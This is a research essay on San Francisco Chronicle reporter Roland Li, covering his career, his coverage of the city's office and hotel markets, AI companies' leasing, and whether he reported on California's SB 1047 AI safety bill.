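# Roland Li: Business Reporter at the San Francisco Chronicle

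## His career before the Chronicle, from interviews and notices

Roland Li joined the San Francisco Chronicle, the city's main daily newspaper, in 2018 from the San Francisco Business Times, a weekly about local companies. Before that, he worked for business publications in New York. For much of his career he has covered commercial property, including who rents and owns office buildings and who has stopped paying for them. He also wrote a 2016 book about professional video gaming.

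In San Francisco, a reporter whose beat, or regular subject, is property starts covering technology companies fairly soon, because they rent so much of the space. Steve Dunn, a Bay Area property executive, told CommercialSearch, a commercial real estate trade site, that San Francisco had "always been a strong tech market". The city led the country in newly finished office space in the first half of 2025, with 1.7 million square feet, most of it from technology and life science companies. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there, and a property reporter has the same reasons to follow their leases as those of a bank or law firm.

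Li has probably written about AI companies, but the claims that AI became a main part of his beat and that he covered the fight over SB 1047 need more support. That California bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, and the governor vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Li's bylines are the best evidence on both claims. His earlier career can't settle either one, but it gives a fair idea of the kind of reporter the Chronicle hired.

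### New York

Li was born in Beijing in 1988. He was briefly a pre-medical student, then studied journalism and history at New York University, where his last semester was in 2010. He then worked full time for Real Estate Weekly, a trade publication for brokers, landlords and lenders, and for the International Business Times, a general business news site. Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism, lists both jobs without dates in the biography above its June 2016 interview with him.

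It also lists larger publications: the Wall Street Journal, the New York Times, the New York Observer and Interview magazine. On his own website, Li adds the Huffington Post and "a variety of local outlets and trade publications". His work "has appeared in" these publications, a phrase that usually refers to freelance contributions and doesn't show how many articles he wrote. In his account of the New York years, only the two business publications were full-time jobs.

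Nearly all of this comes from one source, most likely Li's own author biography. The introduction to the 2016 interview, the later notice of his hiring by the Chronicle and the author biography in StoryBundle's *Good Luck Have Fun* listing share whole sentences, including the phrase about pre-med, so the three together are about as much evidence as one. This is normal for a working reporter, and the details are consistent. Eight years in New York before a move in January 2015 puts his arrival around 2006, when he would have been eighteen and starting college.

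### The property beat in San Francisco

In January 2015 Li moved across the country to work for the Business Times, covering real estate and economic development, the newsroom's term for what cities do to attract and keep employers, such as tax breaks, rezoning and large building projects.

Li joined the Business Times just after J.K. Dineen, a real estate reporter there for eight years, left for the Chronicle. Roush (2014) reported Dineen's move on Talking Biz News on November 12 but did not name a successor, so only the timing suggests that Li replaced him. Li's real estate editor was probably Emily Fancher. Roush wrote in *Fancher leaving San Fran Biz Times for San Francisco Chronicle* (2019) that she led the Business Times's real estate coverage and worked with its property reporters on daily web stories. She also helped a team of seven reporters with "source development and beat-building".

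A commercial property reporter watches a handful of events, and each one gives away something different about a company or a city.

An office lease is a contract to rent space for a fixed term, often five or ten years. Companies seldom publish their hiring plans, but they need space for their workers. By a common rule of thumb, an office needs 150 to 200 square feet per worker, so a firm that leases 100,000 square feet has room for about 500 to 670 people. It may never hire them, but a lease is still a more expensive way to signal intent than a press release, because the firm owes the rent whether or not it hires.

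In a sublease, a tenant rents its space to another tenant but still owes rent to the landlord. A company that offers half its floors for sublease has usually cut staff, sent people home to work or rented too much space, and the reporter has to find out which. Sublease space also tends to be cheap, since the original tenant only wants to recover part of the rent it owes, and enough of it will lower rents nearby.

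The vacancy rate is the share of a market's office space that is empty. If 20 million of a city's 80 million square feet of offices are empty, the rate is 25 percent. The brokerage firms that compile these figures don't all use the same definition. Some may count a floor that a company rents but never uses as occupied, while others count it as vacant, so two firms can publish different rates for the same city in the same month.

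An office owner may default on a loan because they are broke, or because the building is worth less than the debt. Buyers value an office building roughly by dividing its yearly income, after running costs, by the return they demand. If a tower earns $10 million a year and buyers want 5 percent, it is worth about $200 million, and a bank might comfortably lend $120 million against it. If tenants then leave, income drops to $6 million, and nervous buyers want 7.5 percent, the tower is worth $80 million. The owner now owes $40 million more than the building would sell for, and may decide to stop paying even if they have the money.

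After a default, the lender can force a sale, and in California this usually happens without a court case. The lender's trustee records a notice of default with the county, waits about three months, announces an auction and sells the building. These filings are public, and reporters read them. The price also matters to other owners on the street, who can use it to estimate what their own buildings might bring, and to the county, because a change of ownership resets the value on which it charges property tax.

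Not much else about the beat is public. A reporter can learn of a big lease before it is announced only from someone who knows about the deal, and that person often has a reason to talk. For example, a landlord's broker with ten floors left to fill would want people to know that a famous company has taken the first five. When Blanca Torres, another Business Times property reporter, left the paper, she thanked "developers, architects, planners and builders" and sources whose information "turned into big scoops". She also said that covering the beat had taught her that the way cities look and feel "is a choice", according to Talking Biz News' *SF Biz Times reporter Torres departs for KQED*. Li described his own work in 2016 as "mostly" daily scoops, or exclusives, which are stories that an outlet says it is the first to report.

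### The esports book

The fullest evidence of how Li works comes from a book he worked on during nights and weekends, *Good Luck Have Fun: The Rise of eSports*, which Skyhorse Publishing released on June 7, 2016. Esports are organized video game competitions with professional teams, prize money and large, mostly online audiences.

Li had played video games since the strategy game *Warcraft* appeared in 1994. He began following competitive gaming in 2010, when the release of *StarCraft II* brought a jump in online viewers and tournaments, and he wrote his first feature on the subject at the end of 2011. Late in 2014 he wrote about video game betting for Polygon, a games news site. Maxim Brown, an editor at Skyhorse who was already looking for someone to write a book on esports, read the article and approached Li. Brown later told him that he had liked its "serious business angle", whereas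 other coverage dwelt on how strange it is to watch other people play video games.

Li gave that account, and most of what follows, in the email interview with Talking Biz News. He drafted a proposal that followed four games in chronological order (*Counter-Strike*, *StarCraft II*, *League of Legends* and *DOTA 2*) and added the origins of Twitch, the live-streaming site that Amazon bought for about $1 billion. His contacts were all in real estate, so he "had to build a source network from scratch" while working full-time in a city he had just moved to. Few players or team owners had public email addresses, so he looked for them on LinkedIn and asked each person who talked to him to introduce him to others. Dozens ignored him or dropped out, but a little over 50 talked to him.

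Sources who are asked for introductions tend to introduce their friends, so a reporter who starts with one team's circle can end up with that circle's version of events. Li did not say how he guarded against this, but planning the book around four separate games would have helped, because he had to start again with each one.

A bigger gap was that Riot Games, Blizzard Entertainment and Valve Software, the companies behind those games, all ignored Li or declined to talk. This matters more than it would in a book about football, which nobody owns, because a video game's developer owns it and can change its rules or license its tournaments as it likes. Li instead interviewed two former employees, David Ting from Blizzard and Nick Allen from Riot, who he said "helped immensely with their insight". He also drew on conference talks, speeches and interviews that executives had given to other publications.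 Former employees can explain how a company made its decisions while they were there, but they know less about its current plans and may hold grudges. Speeches are on the record and safe to quote, but they contain what the company wanted people to hear. Neither replaces an executive answering a hostile question. Li seems to have agreed, since he hoped developers would "actually participate" in future books.

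The finished text ran to more than 70,000 words, and his longest piece until then had been about 5,000. He said it took dozens of rewrites and tweaks, and that he had to think much harder about structure than daily news required.

Asked why the subject deserved a book, Li cited its lack of labor standards, its match-fixing (players losing on purpose, usually so that someone can win a bet) and its struggles with gender diversity. He pointed to the "enormous amount of money" coming into a "largely unregulated" industry as businessmen and celebrities bought teams. He also wanted to explain the subject to fans' parents.

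Li was also plainly a fan. When he announced the book on a forum for *StarCraft* players, he promised "the passion, pain and joy" of the people who had built the industry, and called his work "the most comprehensive history" of competitive gaming's growth. Talking Biz News's introduction to the interview makes the same claim in nearly the same sentence, so it is probably Li's own description of his book.

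Publishers Weekly ran a one-paragraph review of *Good Luck Have Fun* on May 16, 2016, three weeks before the book came out. The reviewer called it "an in-depth look" and singled out its account of Alex Garfield, who discovered *Counter-Strike* in 2000, joined the team Evil Geniuses, and later started an esports company that he sold to Amazon in 2014 for a large profit. The reviewer thought Garfield's career let Li explore South Korea's early dominance, the industry's misogyny, and the way esports remained "a digital Wild West" despite millions in new investment. This is some reassurance that Li's enthusiasm did not keep him from covering the industry's problems. The reviewer did not discuss Li's sourcing or the missing developers. The library magazine Booklist thought the book would interest "ardent gamers" and readers curious about how a new sport begins, but this comes from the bookseller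 BookCurl's listing, which probably quotes only the favorable parts of the review. NewSouth Books' listing says a paperback followed in September 2017.

Li has said little in public about his aims. On his website he wrote that his "basic goal is to provide value" and that a good story reveals something about human nature or the world, which most reporters would agree with. He also listed the subjects he had "reported extensively on": business, music, media, real estate and technology. Technology was therefore among his interests well before he reached the Chronicle, even though his job at the Business Times was to cover property.

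### The move to the Chronicle

The Chronicle hired Li "to cover real estate and business", Talking Biz News reported. He had been at the Business Times for nearly three and a half years. The order of posts on the site dates the notice to within a week. It appeared shortly after the May 31 roundup in *Talking Biz News Today* (Roush, 2018) and before a post about a departing Atlanta reporter, with a quote from a June 4 tweet, that was in the June 6 edition of *Talking Biz News Today* (Roush, 2018).

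Li's move was a common one. Dineen had made it in 2014, and Fancher would make it in 2019. The Chronicle had also been adding business reporters for some time. In December 2016 it hired three at once, one to cover media, law and telecommunications, one to cover business and technology, and one to cover health care (Roush, *San Francisco Chronicle hires three business reporters*, 2016).

For the question about AI, the job description "real estate and business" is good evidence of what the Chronicle wanted when it hired Li in 2018, but poor evidence of what he was writing five years later. Someone else covered technology at the time. In September 2018, the paper hired Melia Robinson Russell from Business Insider to cover "people and companies in the tech industry", according to Roush (2018), in *SF Chronicle hires Business Insider's Russell to cover tech*. Russell would have been the first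 to cover an AI start-up, and Li would have covered its search for office space.

That division changed in September 2023, when the Chronicle hired Laura Waxmann, who had succeeded Torres at the Business Times, to cover commercial real estate and its role in downtown's recovery, as Roush reported in *SF Chronicle hires Waxmann to cover commercial real estate* (2023). This put a second reporter on Li's original subject, and Roush did not report how the two would split the work. As of December 2025, the *Roland Li* entry in Prowly, a database that publicists use to decide whom to email, still listed him under business and real estate. The recent articles in the entry included two business stories that were not about real estate, one on robotaxis and ride-hailing cars on Market Street and the other on a message from Instagram's chief to employees.

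## His Chronicle reporting on property, employers and the local economy

At the Chronicle, Li kept covering building leases, but his stories were increasingly about the tenants. In 2018 he covered the payments company Square's lease of all the offices at Uptown Station, a former department store in Oakland. His 2019 coverage of Facebook's plan to put $1 billion into housing dealt with land and construction, and also with an employer whose well-paid workers had helped push up local rents.

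After the pandemic emptied the offices, property stories came to depend on what employers told their staff about where to work. In 2020 Li covered Uber's attempts to sublease space it no longer needed. In 2021 he covered the business software company Salesforce as it moved to flexible work. The company announced that most employees would come in one to three days a week once it was safe, and that only the smallest group would come in four or five. Brand (2021), in *Salesforce extends telecommuting beyond COVID*, put the company's San Francisco workforce at about 10,000, the largest of any private employer in the city. Facebook, Twitter, Square and Dropbox had announced similar plans.

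### From one tenant to the city budget

If those 10,000 people come in two days out of five, 6,000 of them are absent on an average day. If each would have spent $15 on lunch, nearby cafés lose $90,000 a day. The cafés take the loss first because they have no contract with the office workers.

The rent doesn't change until the lease ends, even if the tenant sublets some floors. Then the tenant renews for less space or leaves, and the building's income and value fall.

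San Francisco can lose business tax revenue gradually as employees work from home outside the city, and suddenly when a large company leaves. The city taxes many office companies on the share of their business that they do there, and measures that share partly by payroll. If a programmer works from home in Oakland three days a week, three-fifths of her salary no longer counts toward the city's share. The city estimated the effect of remote work at $484 million for 2021. When Li posted about the city's report in July 2023, he pointed out that the five biggest taxpayers paid 24 percent of all business taxes, so a single relocation could hurt. SFist's *City report says remote work cost SF $484 million in tax revenue* (2023) quoted his post and added the report's caution that the $484 million was "not a real budgetary loss". The figure compares what companies owed with what they would have owed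 if their staff had been in the office, and city revenue never fell by that much.

Property tax reacts more slowly. Under Proposition 13, which California voters passed in 1978, a building's taxable value starts at its purchase price and rises by at most 2 percent a year until the building changes hands. A tower bought for $200 million in 2005 would have a taxable value of up to about $280 million in 2022. If its market value then fell from $500 million to $350 million, the tax bill wouldn't change.

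Ted Egan, the city's chief economist, wrote *Response to Letter of Inquiry Regarding Downtown Commercial Property* (2022) at a city supervisor's request. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, the memo put office vacancy at 24 percent in the third quarter of 2022, up from roughly 5 percent before the pandemic, and cited a forecast by the property firm JLL that between 19.5 and 25.3 percent of the space would stay empty through 2026. Egan expected long leases and Proposition 13 to limit the losses for a time, but he warned of "sizable reductions" in property tax from offices if demand did not recover. In his worst case, Bisnow reported, vacancy would reach 31 percent by the end of 2023.

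The forecasts were too hopeful. Hughes Marino's *Q2 2026 San Francisco Office Market Report* (2026) gives a rate of 34.7 percent for mid-2025 and about 29.7 percent a year later. It credits the Chronicle for the numbers without naming a reporter, so they could equally come from Waxmann's work or Li's. The brokerage CBRE's *San Francisco Office Figures Q1 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure of 30.4 percent for the first quarter.

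Fortune (2022) reported that in December 2022 city budget officials cut their two-year revenue forecast by $179.3 million for business tax and $261 million for property tax. The property tax cut was larger than Egan's worst case from a month earlier, a loss of $200 million over five years, but his estimate covered only the effect of empty offices on commercial property values, while the budget forecast covered all property.

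In 2021 Li also covered the difficulty of turning the offices into housing, which the city is short of. Office towers tend to have deep floors, with the elevators and bathrooms in the middle. Apartments need bedroom windows and their own kitchens and bathrooms, so a builder has to run new pipes through every floor and find a use for the dark space at the center. The owner also has to wait for the remaining tenants to leave, and their leases end in different years.

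Like Li, Chronicle reporter Noah Arroyo covered the slump. He wrote a series about downtown's present and possible future, which he discussed on public radio in KALW's *The bleak present and possible future of San Francisco's downtown* (2022).

### What he covered in 2025

Li's Bluesky profile gave his title in 2025 as "Business Reporter". The media database Prowly lists him as "Business Reporter & Editor", but his own profile is probably more accurate.

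Li linked to Chronicle stories in 20 posts between July 25 and October 3, 2025. Reporters also share their colleagues' work, so the posts are weaker evidence than bylines, but they give a good idea of his range. Nine were about commercial property and two about apartment rents. The other nine covered unemployment, layoffs, tariffs, tourism, imports, high-paying jobs, remote work for state employees and the sequel to a San Francisco studio's video game.

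Li reported on the former Mid-Market headquarters of Zendesk, a customer service software company. The owner bought the building, 1019 Market Street, for $48 million in 2014 and defaulted in April 2025, and it was heading for a foreclosure auction after losing 80 percent of its value. If the 80 percent is measured from the purchase price, the building was worth about $9.6 million. Its taxable value could have grown to about $60 million by then, so a sale at $9.6 million would remove most of its property tax, unless the owner had already won a reduction. Li noted that Zendesk had benefited from the "Twitter tax break", an exemption the city had used to draw companies to the area. The lost property tax would add to the revenue the city gave up through that exemption.

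Li also reported some good news in Mid-Market. X, formerly Twitter, had found the first subtenant for its old headquarters there, the vehicle automation company Motive. Real estate brokers had started calling the neighborhood "Lower Hayes", after the more fashionable Hayes Valley nearby. Li put the name in quotation marks and attributed it to the brokers.

In July, Li reported that Apple would pay $365 million for an office complex in Sunnyvale, its third large Bay Area purchase of the year. The three deals totaled $882 million for nine buildings. These Silicon Valley campuses, with a cash-rich buyer, had little in common with Zendesk's former offices on a half-deserted stretch of Market Street, though both were part of the same regional office market.

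Li's stories on jobs covered the whole state. California's unemployment rate reached 5.5 percent, the highest in the country, and Li posted a story about it in August and another in September. The rate comes from a survey of households and counts people who are looking for work. A separate survey of employers, which counts jobs, showed that California had lost jobs in five of the previous eight months. San Francisco apartment rents still rose 11.5 percent in the year to August, since a shortage of apartments can raise a city's rents even when hiring across the state is weak.

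By late 2025 Li's subjects included shops and their customers. Prowly's entry lists recent articles on a Safeway closing, the chain's fourth in the Bay Area in just over a year, and on businesses whose customers pay with federal food aid, which almost 700,000 Bay Area residents receive. Another article mapped retail spending, which was above its pre-pandemic level in only four San Francisco neighborhoods. An article on Union Square, the main shopping district, described a comeback, with falling retail vacancy and rising visitor numbers, but left two major questions open. *San Francisco Recovery Slumps as the Future of Its Downtown Mall Hangs*, from the public broadcaster KQED, was gloomier. It also reported an improvement in retail vacancy, but added that gains in foot traffic had tapered off and new business registrations had crashed. The mall, San Francisco Centre, has 1.5 million square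 feet and was 93 percent empty in September, when Li posted a story in which experts doubted that it would ever become housing.

### The two hotels

The best example of Li following one property story for months is his coverage of the sale of the Hilton San Francisco Union Square and Parc 55, two neighboring hotels with 2,942 rooms between them. Their owner, Park Hotels & Resorts, stopped paying its $725 million mortgage in 2023. The loan was non-recourse, meaning the lender could take the hotels but not pursue Park's other assets, so Park could walk away. The original lender had packaged the debt into securities, so bondholders owned it. That October, a court put the hotels under a receiver, an outsider who runs a property and sells it for the creditors.

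The sale took two years. The Real Deal's *Two of San Francisco's largest hotels sell to unnamed buyer* (2025) reported that on August 6 a judge extended the deadline for the fourth time, to October 29. Two days later Li posted that the hotels were about to be sold, and on September 2 he posted an exclusive naming the buyers. The property news site's next story, *Distressed San Francisco hotels find buyers* (2025), credited the Chronicle with identifying them as Newbond Holdings and Conversant Capital and reporting that they had put down two deposits of $10 million each. The price was blacked out in the court filings.

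The price came out in November. Li's article put it at $408 million, down nearly 75 percent from the earlier value, and Goodwin (2025), the law firm that advised Newbond, gave the same price. The earlier value was $1.561 billion, so the drop was 73.9 percent.

However, the $1.561 billion was an appraisal, and nobody had paid that much for the hotels. Hotel Investment Today's *Deal activity November 17 25 2025* (2025) traces the discount to appraised values in a 2016 financing, and CoStar News' *Credit report cuts $1 billion off value* (2024) connects the 2016 valuation with the $725 million loan. An appraiser had estimated what the hotels would sell for in a boom, so that a lender could decide how much to lend. The loan must have looked safe at 46 percent of that estimate.

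Later estimates show when the value disappeared:

| Date | Value | Per room | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.561 billion | $531,000 | Appraisal for a loan |
| July 2024 | $533 million | $181,000 | Credit rating agency's valuation |
| July 2025 | $450–500 million | $153,000–170,000 | Appraisal in a bondholder report |
| November 2025 | $408 million | $139,000 | Sale price |

Almost 90 percent of the fall in value had already happened on paper by the summer of 2024, more than a year before the sale. The news in November was that buyers would pay 9 to 18 percent less than the most recent appraisal. The price was $317 million below the original loan, so the bondholders probably took some of the loss. How much they lost depends on the terms of the old mortgage, which the buyers took over and restructured.

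The hotels lost value partly because of the empty offices. Park blamed record office vacancy, along with street conditions and a weak convention calendar, according to Bisnow's *San Francisco's Hilton Union Square, Parc 55 Sell For $408M*. Alan Reay, a hotel broker, also put office vacancy first when he explained the decline to Hotel Investment Today. Business travelers come to see people in offices, and conventions fill the rooms those travelers don't use. Li also reported in November that Microsoft would bring its Ignite conference back to the city in 2026, which was good news for the hotels' new owners. The conference had drawn 20,000 people that week and would generate an estimated $68 million.

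In August, Li's story had described investors' interest in the hotels as a possible sign that downtown was rebounding. The very low sale price is compatible with a rebound, because a new owner who paid $139,000 a room can make money in a market that would have ruined the old one. The hotel industry named the deal transaction of the year at an investment conference, according to CoStar News' *Parc 55, Hilton Union Square deal marks new era* (2026).

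### How he gets the stories

Seven of the 20 stories that Li posted in the summer and fall of 2025 were labeled "exclusive," and six of those were about commercial property. The other was about a 31 percent jump in July imports at the Port of Oakland, as companies hurried to get goods in before tariffs. Li's range had widened a good deal since 2018, but most of his scoops were still about commercial property, which he had covered at the Business Times.

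Several of those stories were about deals that had not closed. Apple was "to buy" the Sunnyvale complex, and the New York property heir Lloyd Goldman's company was "in contract" for a 261-room hotel at Lake Tahoe. County records don't show a buyer's name until the deed is filed after closing, so Li must have had another source, most likely someone involved in the deal or a document from it. The Zendesk auction is different because foreclosure filings are public. The record label Empire wanted a concert venue on the roof of its new headquarters, a vacant building it had bought for $22.5 million. Li could compare that price with the $82 million the building had sold for in 2019.

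Court filings can mislead too. Hotel Investment Today at first named the Witkoff Group as a third buyer of the San Francisco hotels. Witkoff then told the publication that it was not a buyer and that the filings did not match the signed agreements. The Real Deal's summary of the Chronicle story names only the two actual buyers.

Reporters covering layoffs can use the notices that California employers generally have to give 60 days before a mass layoff, which include the number of jobs and the location. Companies often announce only a worldwide total, or nothing. In August, Li posted a story about Oracle cutting 188 Bay Area workers, the sort of exact local count that these notices provide. Li also covers layoffs with colleagues, and the Chronicle's *Tech Chronicle* feed lists Aidin Vaziri and Li together on an April 2024 story about layoffs at Google.

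Much of the rest comes from official reports, which vary in reliability. The Port of Oakland counts containers, so its import figure is close to a fact. Job numbers are estimates that the government later revises, as it did with California's July figures. San Francisco's report on tariffs, which Li posted in September, projected 18,000 lost jobs and $5,600 in average lost income by 2045. Those projections come from an economic model and assume that tariffs stay in place for 20 years.

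## AI in his reporting, and the record on SB 1047

AI companies first became part of Li's beat as office tenants. In 2020 he covered Uber's attempts to sublease offices it no longer needed. In October 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, subleased two of the four buildings at Uber's headquarters in Mission Bay, a district south of downtown. The Real Deal's *OpenAI subleases two San Francisco buildings from Uber* (2023) described the 486,600-square-foot lease as the city's largest since 2018. It credited the Chronicle with the news but did not name the reporter.

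Other AI companies moved into offices that an older technology company had stopped using. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, subleased about 175,000 square feet from Airbnb in 2024. Cheap sublease space suits young companies, especially when it's furnished, and the landlord may gain a tenant to replace Airbnb when the original lease ends.

### The office boom in 2026

AI companies leased 2.5 million square feet in San Francisco in 2025, the most since 2018, according to GlobeSt (2026), a property news site. Leasing continued in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took two entire buildings on Howard Street, and The Real Deal (2026) reported in April that it had added three floors nearby. OpenAI subleased part of Dropbox's former headquarters, bringing its total in the city to more than 1 million square feet, all in Mission Bay. Smaller companies also expanded.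 LangChain, which makes tools for building AI software, grew from 11,800 square feet to 70,000 in about a year, according to The Real Deal's *SF’s great AI lease-up continues with latest firm growing nearly sixfold* (2026).

| Tenant | Reported in 2026 | Square feet | Room for roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 300 and 342 Howard Street | February | 484,000 | 2,400–3,200 workers |
| OpenAI, 1800 Owens Street | March | 280,000 | 1,400–1,900 workers |
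| Anthropic, 400 Howard Street | April | 100,000 | 500–670 workers |
| LangChain, 303 Second Street | June | 70,000 | 350–470 workers |

The last column uses a rule of thumb of 150 to 200 square feet per worker. The areas are also approximate. GlobeSt put the tower at 300 Howard at 466,000 square feet, while The Real Deal put Anthropic's lease of the full building at 420,000.

Almost 30 percent of San Francisco's offices were still empty in mid-2026, despite leases like these. The city has more than 80 million square feet of offices, so 2.5 million is only about 3 percent of the total. Some of the new leases also replace old ones. If LangChain gives up its first office, the net gain in occupied space is 58,200 square feet, not 70,000. The property firm JLL said in June that AI leasing was pushing demand back to pre-pandemic levels. That is compatible with a vacancy rate about six times the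 old one, because demand measures how much space companies want now, while vacancy includes everything that emptied out over several bad years.

The recovery is also uneven. CBRE put vacancy at about 29 percent downtown but 17 percent in Mission Bay and neighboring China Basin, according to *SF’s Mission Bay boom brings new restaurants, tech companies and rising rents*, a story on McCarthy Cook's website. The boom does little for landlords with empty towers downtown, a mile or two away. McCarthy Cook is a landlord in China Basin and had an interest in publicizing the story, but the figures are CBRE's.

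The boom has helped the job market less than the office market. The four leases in the table have room for about 4,700 to 6,200 people, some of whom already work for the companies. Bay Area technology companies announced more than 10,000 layoffs in roughly the first half of 2026, over twice as many as by the same point in 2025, according to KALW's *Bay Area tech layoffs top 10,000 this year* (2026), which connected the cuts to the industry's restructuring around AI. Axios described fierce competition for a small pool of top AI workers while much of the wider technology job market struggled. By November, the wealth from AI start-ups had drawn national coverage, including *The AI boom is the biggest gold rush San Francisco's seen yet* (McNamee, Pfeiffer and Intagliata, 2026), a public radio interview about how that wealth was changing the region.

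### Li's stories on AI companies

Li's most detailed known story on an AI company is about a lease. In early November 2025, he reported that Sierra, a start-up that sells AI customer service agents to businesses, was about to rent one of the city's biggest offices. Bret Taylor, chairman of OpenAI and former co-chief executive of Salesforce, founded Sierra in 2023 with Clay Bavor, a former Google executive. Investors had recently valued it at $10 billion. According to The Real Deal's *OpenAI chair, Google vet eye 300K sf in China Basin for startup* (2025), the Chronicle reported that Sierra would take 300,000 square feet at 185 Berry Street. Sierra had about 80,000 square feet at the time.

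The San Francisco Business Times, Li's former employer, also reported the story. Bisnow's *AI Startup Sierra Eyes 300K SF Office Lease In San Francisco* credited the Business Times, which cited anonymous sources, and didn't mention the Chronicle. The Real Deal credited only the Chronicle. The Chronicle and the Business Times seem to have published within a day or so of each other, and it isn't clear which was first.

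Both reported the deal before Sierra had signed it. The lease Sierra signed that month was for 258,000 square feet, 14 percent less than the reported 300,000, according to McCarthy Cook's *Bret Taylor’s Sierra takes massive office space amid AI leasing surge*. McCarthy Cook owns the building with a subsidiary of JPMorgan Chase, so it should know the lease's size. The smaller office has room for about 1,300 to 1,700 people, compared with 1,500 to 2,000 for the larger one.

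The Chronicle's summary of Li's article was still accurate. It called the deal "pending" and said Sierra would lease more than three times the space it occupied, a sensibly cautious description of a deal whose size could still change. The signed lease was for 258,000 square feet, or 3.2 times that space. The Real Deal's headline said Sierra was nearly quadrupling its offices, which was no longer true of the signed lease.

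Later in November Li wrote about Project Prometheus, an AI start-up with Bay Area ties that had reportedly made Amazon founder Jeff Bezos its co-chief executive. The company planned to apply AI to engineering and manufacturing, including for computers, cars and spacecraft. The Chronicle's headline includes the word "reportedly", which normally means that another outlet had the news first, so this was probably a quick local version of a national story. It took less original reporting than the Sierra article, but in one way it is better evidence that Li's beat had moved toward AI. Unlike the Sierra article, which was about an office, it covered who runs an AI company and what the company plans to make, which had been the technology reporter's beat in 2018.

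Li also cited AI in a story about apartment rents. In July 2025 he posted that San Francisco rents had risen 11 percent in a year, the fastest rise in the country, while rents nationally had fallen 0.7 percent. He wrote that AI, the return to the office and "only a trickle of new development" were "making this summer feel like the 2010s", with bidding wars and crowded open houses.

The explanation is plausible. If an AI company hires a few thousand well-paid people who have to live near the office, and the city adds few apartments, the newcomers have to outbid others who want to live there. An 11 percent rise would take a $3,000 monthly rent to $3,330. But Li doesn't say in the post how much of the rise came from AI, and that would be difficult to work out, because an employee whom an older technology company has called back to San Francisco bids for the same apartments as a new OpenAI engineer.

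In an August 2025 story, Li attributed California's unemployment rate to faltering technology employment. Michael Bernick, a former head of the state's employment agency, said in the story that people looking for technology jobs faced their toughest market in years. That autumn, Li also wrote about Amazon's reported plan to lay off up to 30,000 people, more than 8 percent of its office staff. Neither story's summary mentions AI as a cause, and companies cut jobs for many other reasons.

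The Chronicle kept covering AI leases in 2026, but none of the stories that other outlets retold or reprinted can be credited to Li. In March it reported OpenAI's Dropbox sublease, with confirmation from a market report by the brokerage Newmark, and The Real Deal (2026) retold the story without naming a reporter. Another Chronicle story, reprinted as GovTech's *San Francisco’s Next Office Revival May Be Powered by AI*, said that two AI companies were close to renting space in Showplace Square, just west of Mission Bay. Together AI was in talks for 150,000 square feet, and the robotics company Physical Intelligence was close to a deal for about 60,000 in a building that Airbnb was trying to sublease. Airbnb had once occupied some 600,000 square feet in the area and was down to one building. The reprint has no byline. The reporter relied on sources familiar with the negotiations, as Li often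 does, but other property reporters do the same, and the story could just as well be by Laura Waxmann, who also covers property for the Chronicle.

### Was AI a main part of his beat?

By count, few of Li's stories are about AI. Prowly lists 11 of his articles from late 2025, and two are plainly about AI companies, Sierra and Project Prometheus. Of the 20 posts of his own between July and October 2025, only the one on rents mentions AI.

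The count depends somewhat on what qualifies as AI coverage. Prowly also lists Li's article on Waymo, Uber and Lyft on Market Street, which would bring the total to three of 11 if it counts because Waymo's cars drive themselves with AI. Among the posts, the one about X's former headquarters could also be included, since it concerned a new tenant, Motive, that works on vehicle automation. The Sierra story could be left out as a property story.

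The bigger problem is the small sample sizes. Even if Prowly's 11 articles were a random sample of everything Li wrote, finding two about AI would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 52 percent for the true share. For one out of 20, the interval is about 0.1 to 25 percent. The first count is therefore consistent with Li almost never writing about AI or spending half his time on it.

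Neither sample is random. Prowly's list covers a few weeks when Sierra happened to be signing a lease and Bezos was taking a new job. The posts show what Li chose to promote, and he may promote an exclusive about a hotel more eagerly than a rewrite of another outlet's story about a start-up. Both samples end before 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed the leases in the table. If AI came to dominate his reporting that year, these counts would not show it.

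An earlier set of bylines comes from the San Francisco Chronicle's *Tech Chronicle* feed, which carried 12 stories over a few days in April 2024. Li wrote three of them, alone or with a colleague. They covered layoffs at Google, falling sales tax revenue, and Parkmerced, a huge apartment complex at risk of defaulting on a mortgage of nearly $1.8 billion. None was about AI. Chase DiFeliciantonio wrote the two plainly AI-related stories, one about a Stanford report that compared AI systems with people and the other about AI-generated pictures of repainted houses in the Excelsior district.

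That is only 12 stories, but it fits with other evidence. In a 2023 program on AI, a radio station introduced DiFeliciantonio as the Chronicle's tech reporter. So at least until the spring of 2024, the paper had someone else to cover AI as a technology, and Li covered the economy around it.

Together, the three sets contain three AI stories out of 34, or about 9 percent. That figure is rough because the total mixes articles with posts and 2024 with 2025, but it suggests that "a main part of his beat" is an exaggeration for that period. Li's official subjects, which are still business and real estate, also suggest this. A year of his bylines from the Chronicle's archive, sorted by subject, would be much better evidence, especially if the year were 2026.

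### SB 1047

SB 1047 was a bill by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, that applied to AI models costing at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. It would have required developers to take precautions before training and before releasing such a model to prevent "critical harms", which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) summarized as the spread of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, mass-casualty events, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's chamber of commerce led a business coalition against the bill, and CalChamber (2024) also cited opposition letters from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed it, and several other California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom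 for a veto, KQED reported. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of whether they were used for something risky, and that this could give the public false confidence while smaller models turned out to be just as dangerous. A year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic supported this softer bill, which KQED covered in *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

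No article on SB 1047 with Li's byline, alone or shared, has turned up, but one may exist. The Legislature debated the bill for most of 2024, and the fight peaked in August and September. The Chronicle's feed from that April covers only a few days, and Li's available posts and Prowly's list both date from 2025, so none of these sources would show a story he wrote during the peak.

The Chronicle's story on the veto is more informative, because the veto was the bill's biggest news day and a paper normally gives such a story to whoever has been following the subject. Listings name DiFeliciantonio as the author. Li's posts do overlap with the signing of SB 53 on September 29, 2025, but he didn't mention it. He posted on September 25 about a video game and on October 3 about a new university campus in Oakland. He posted so little that week that the omission is weak evidence of what he was working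 on.

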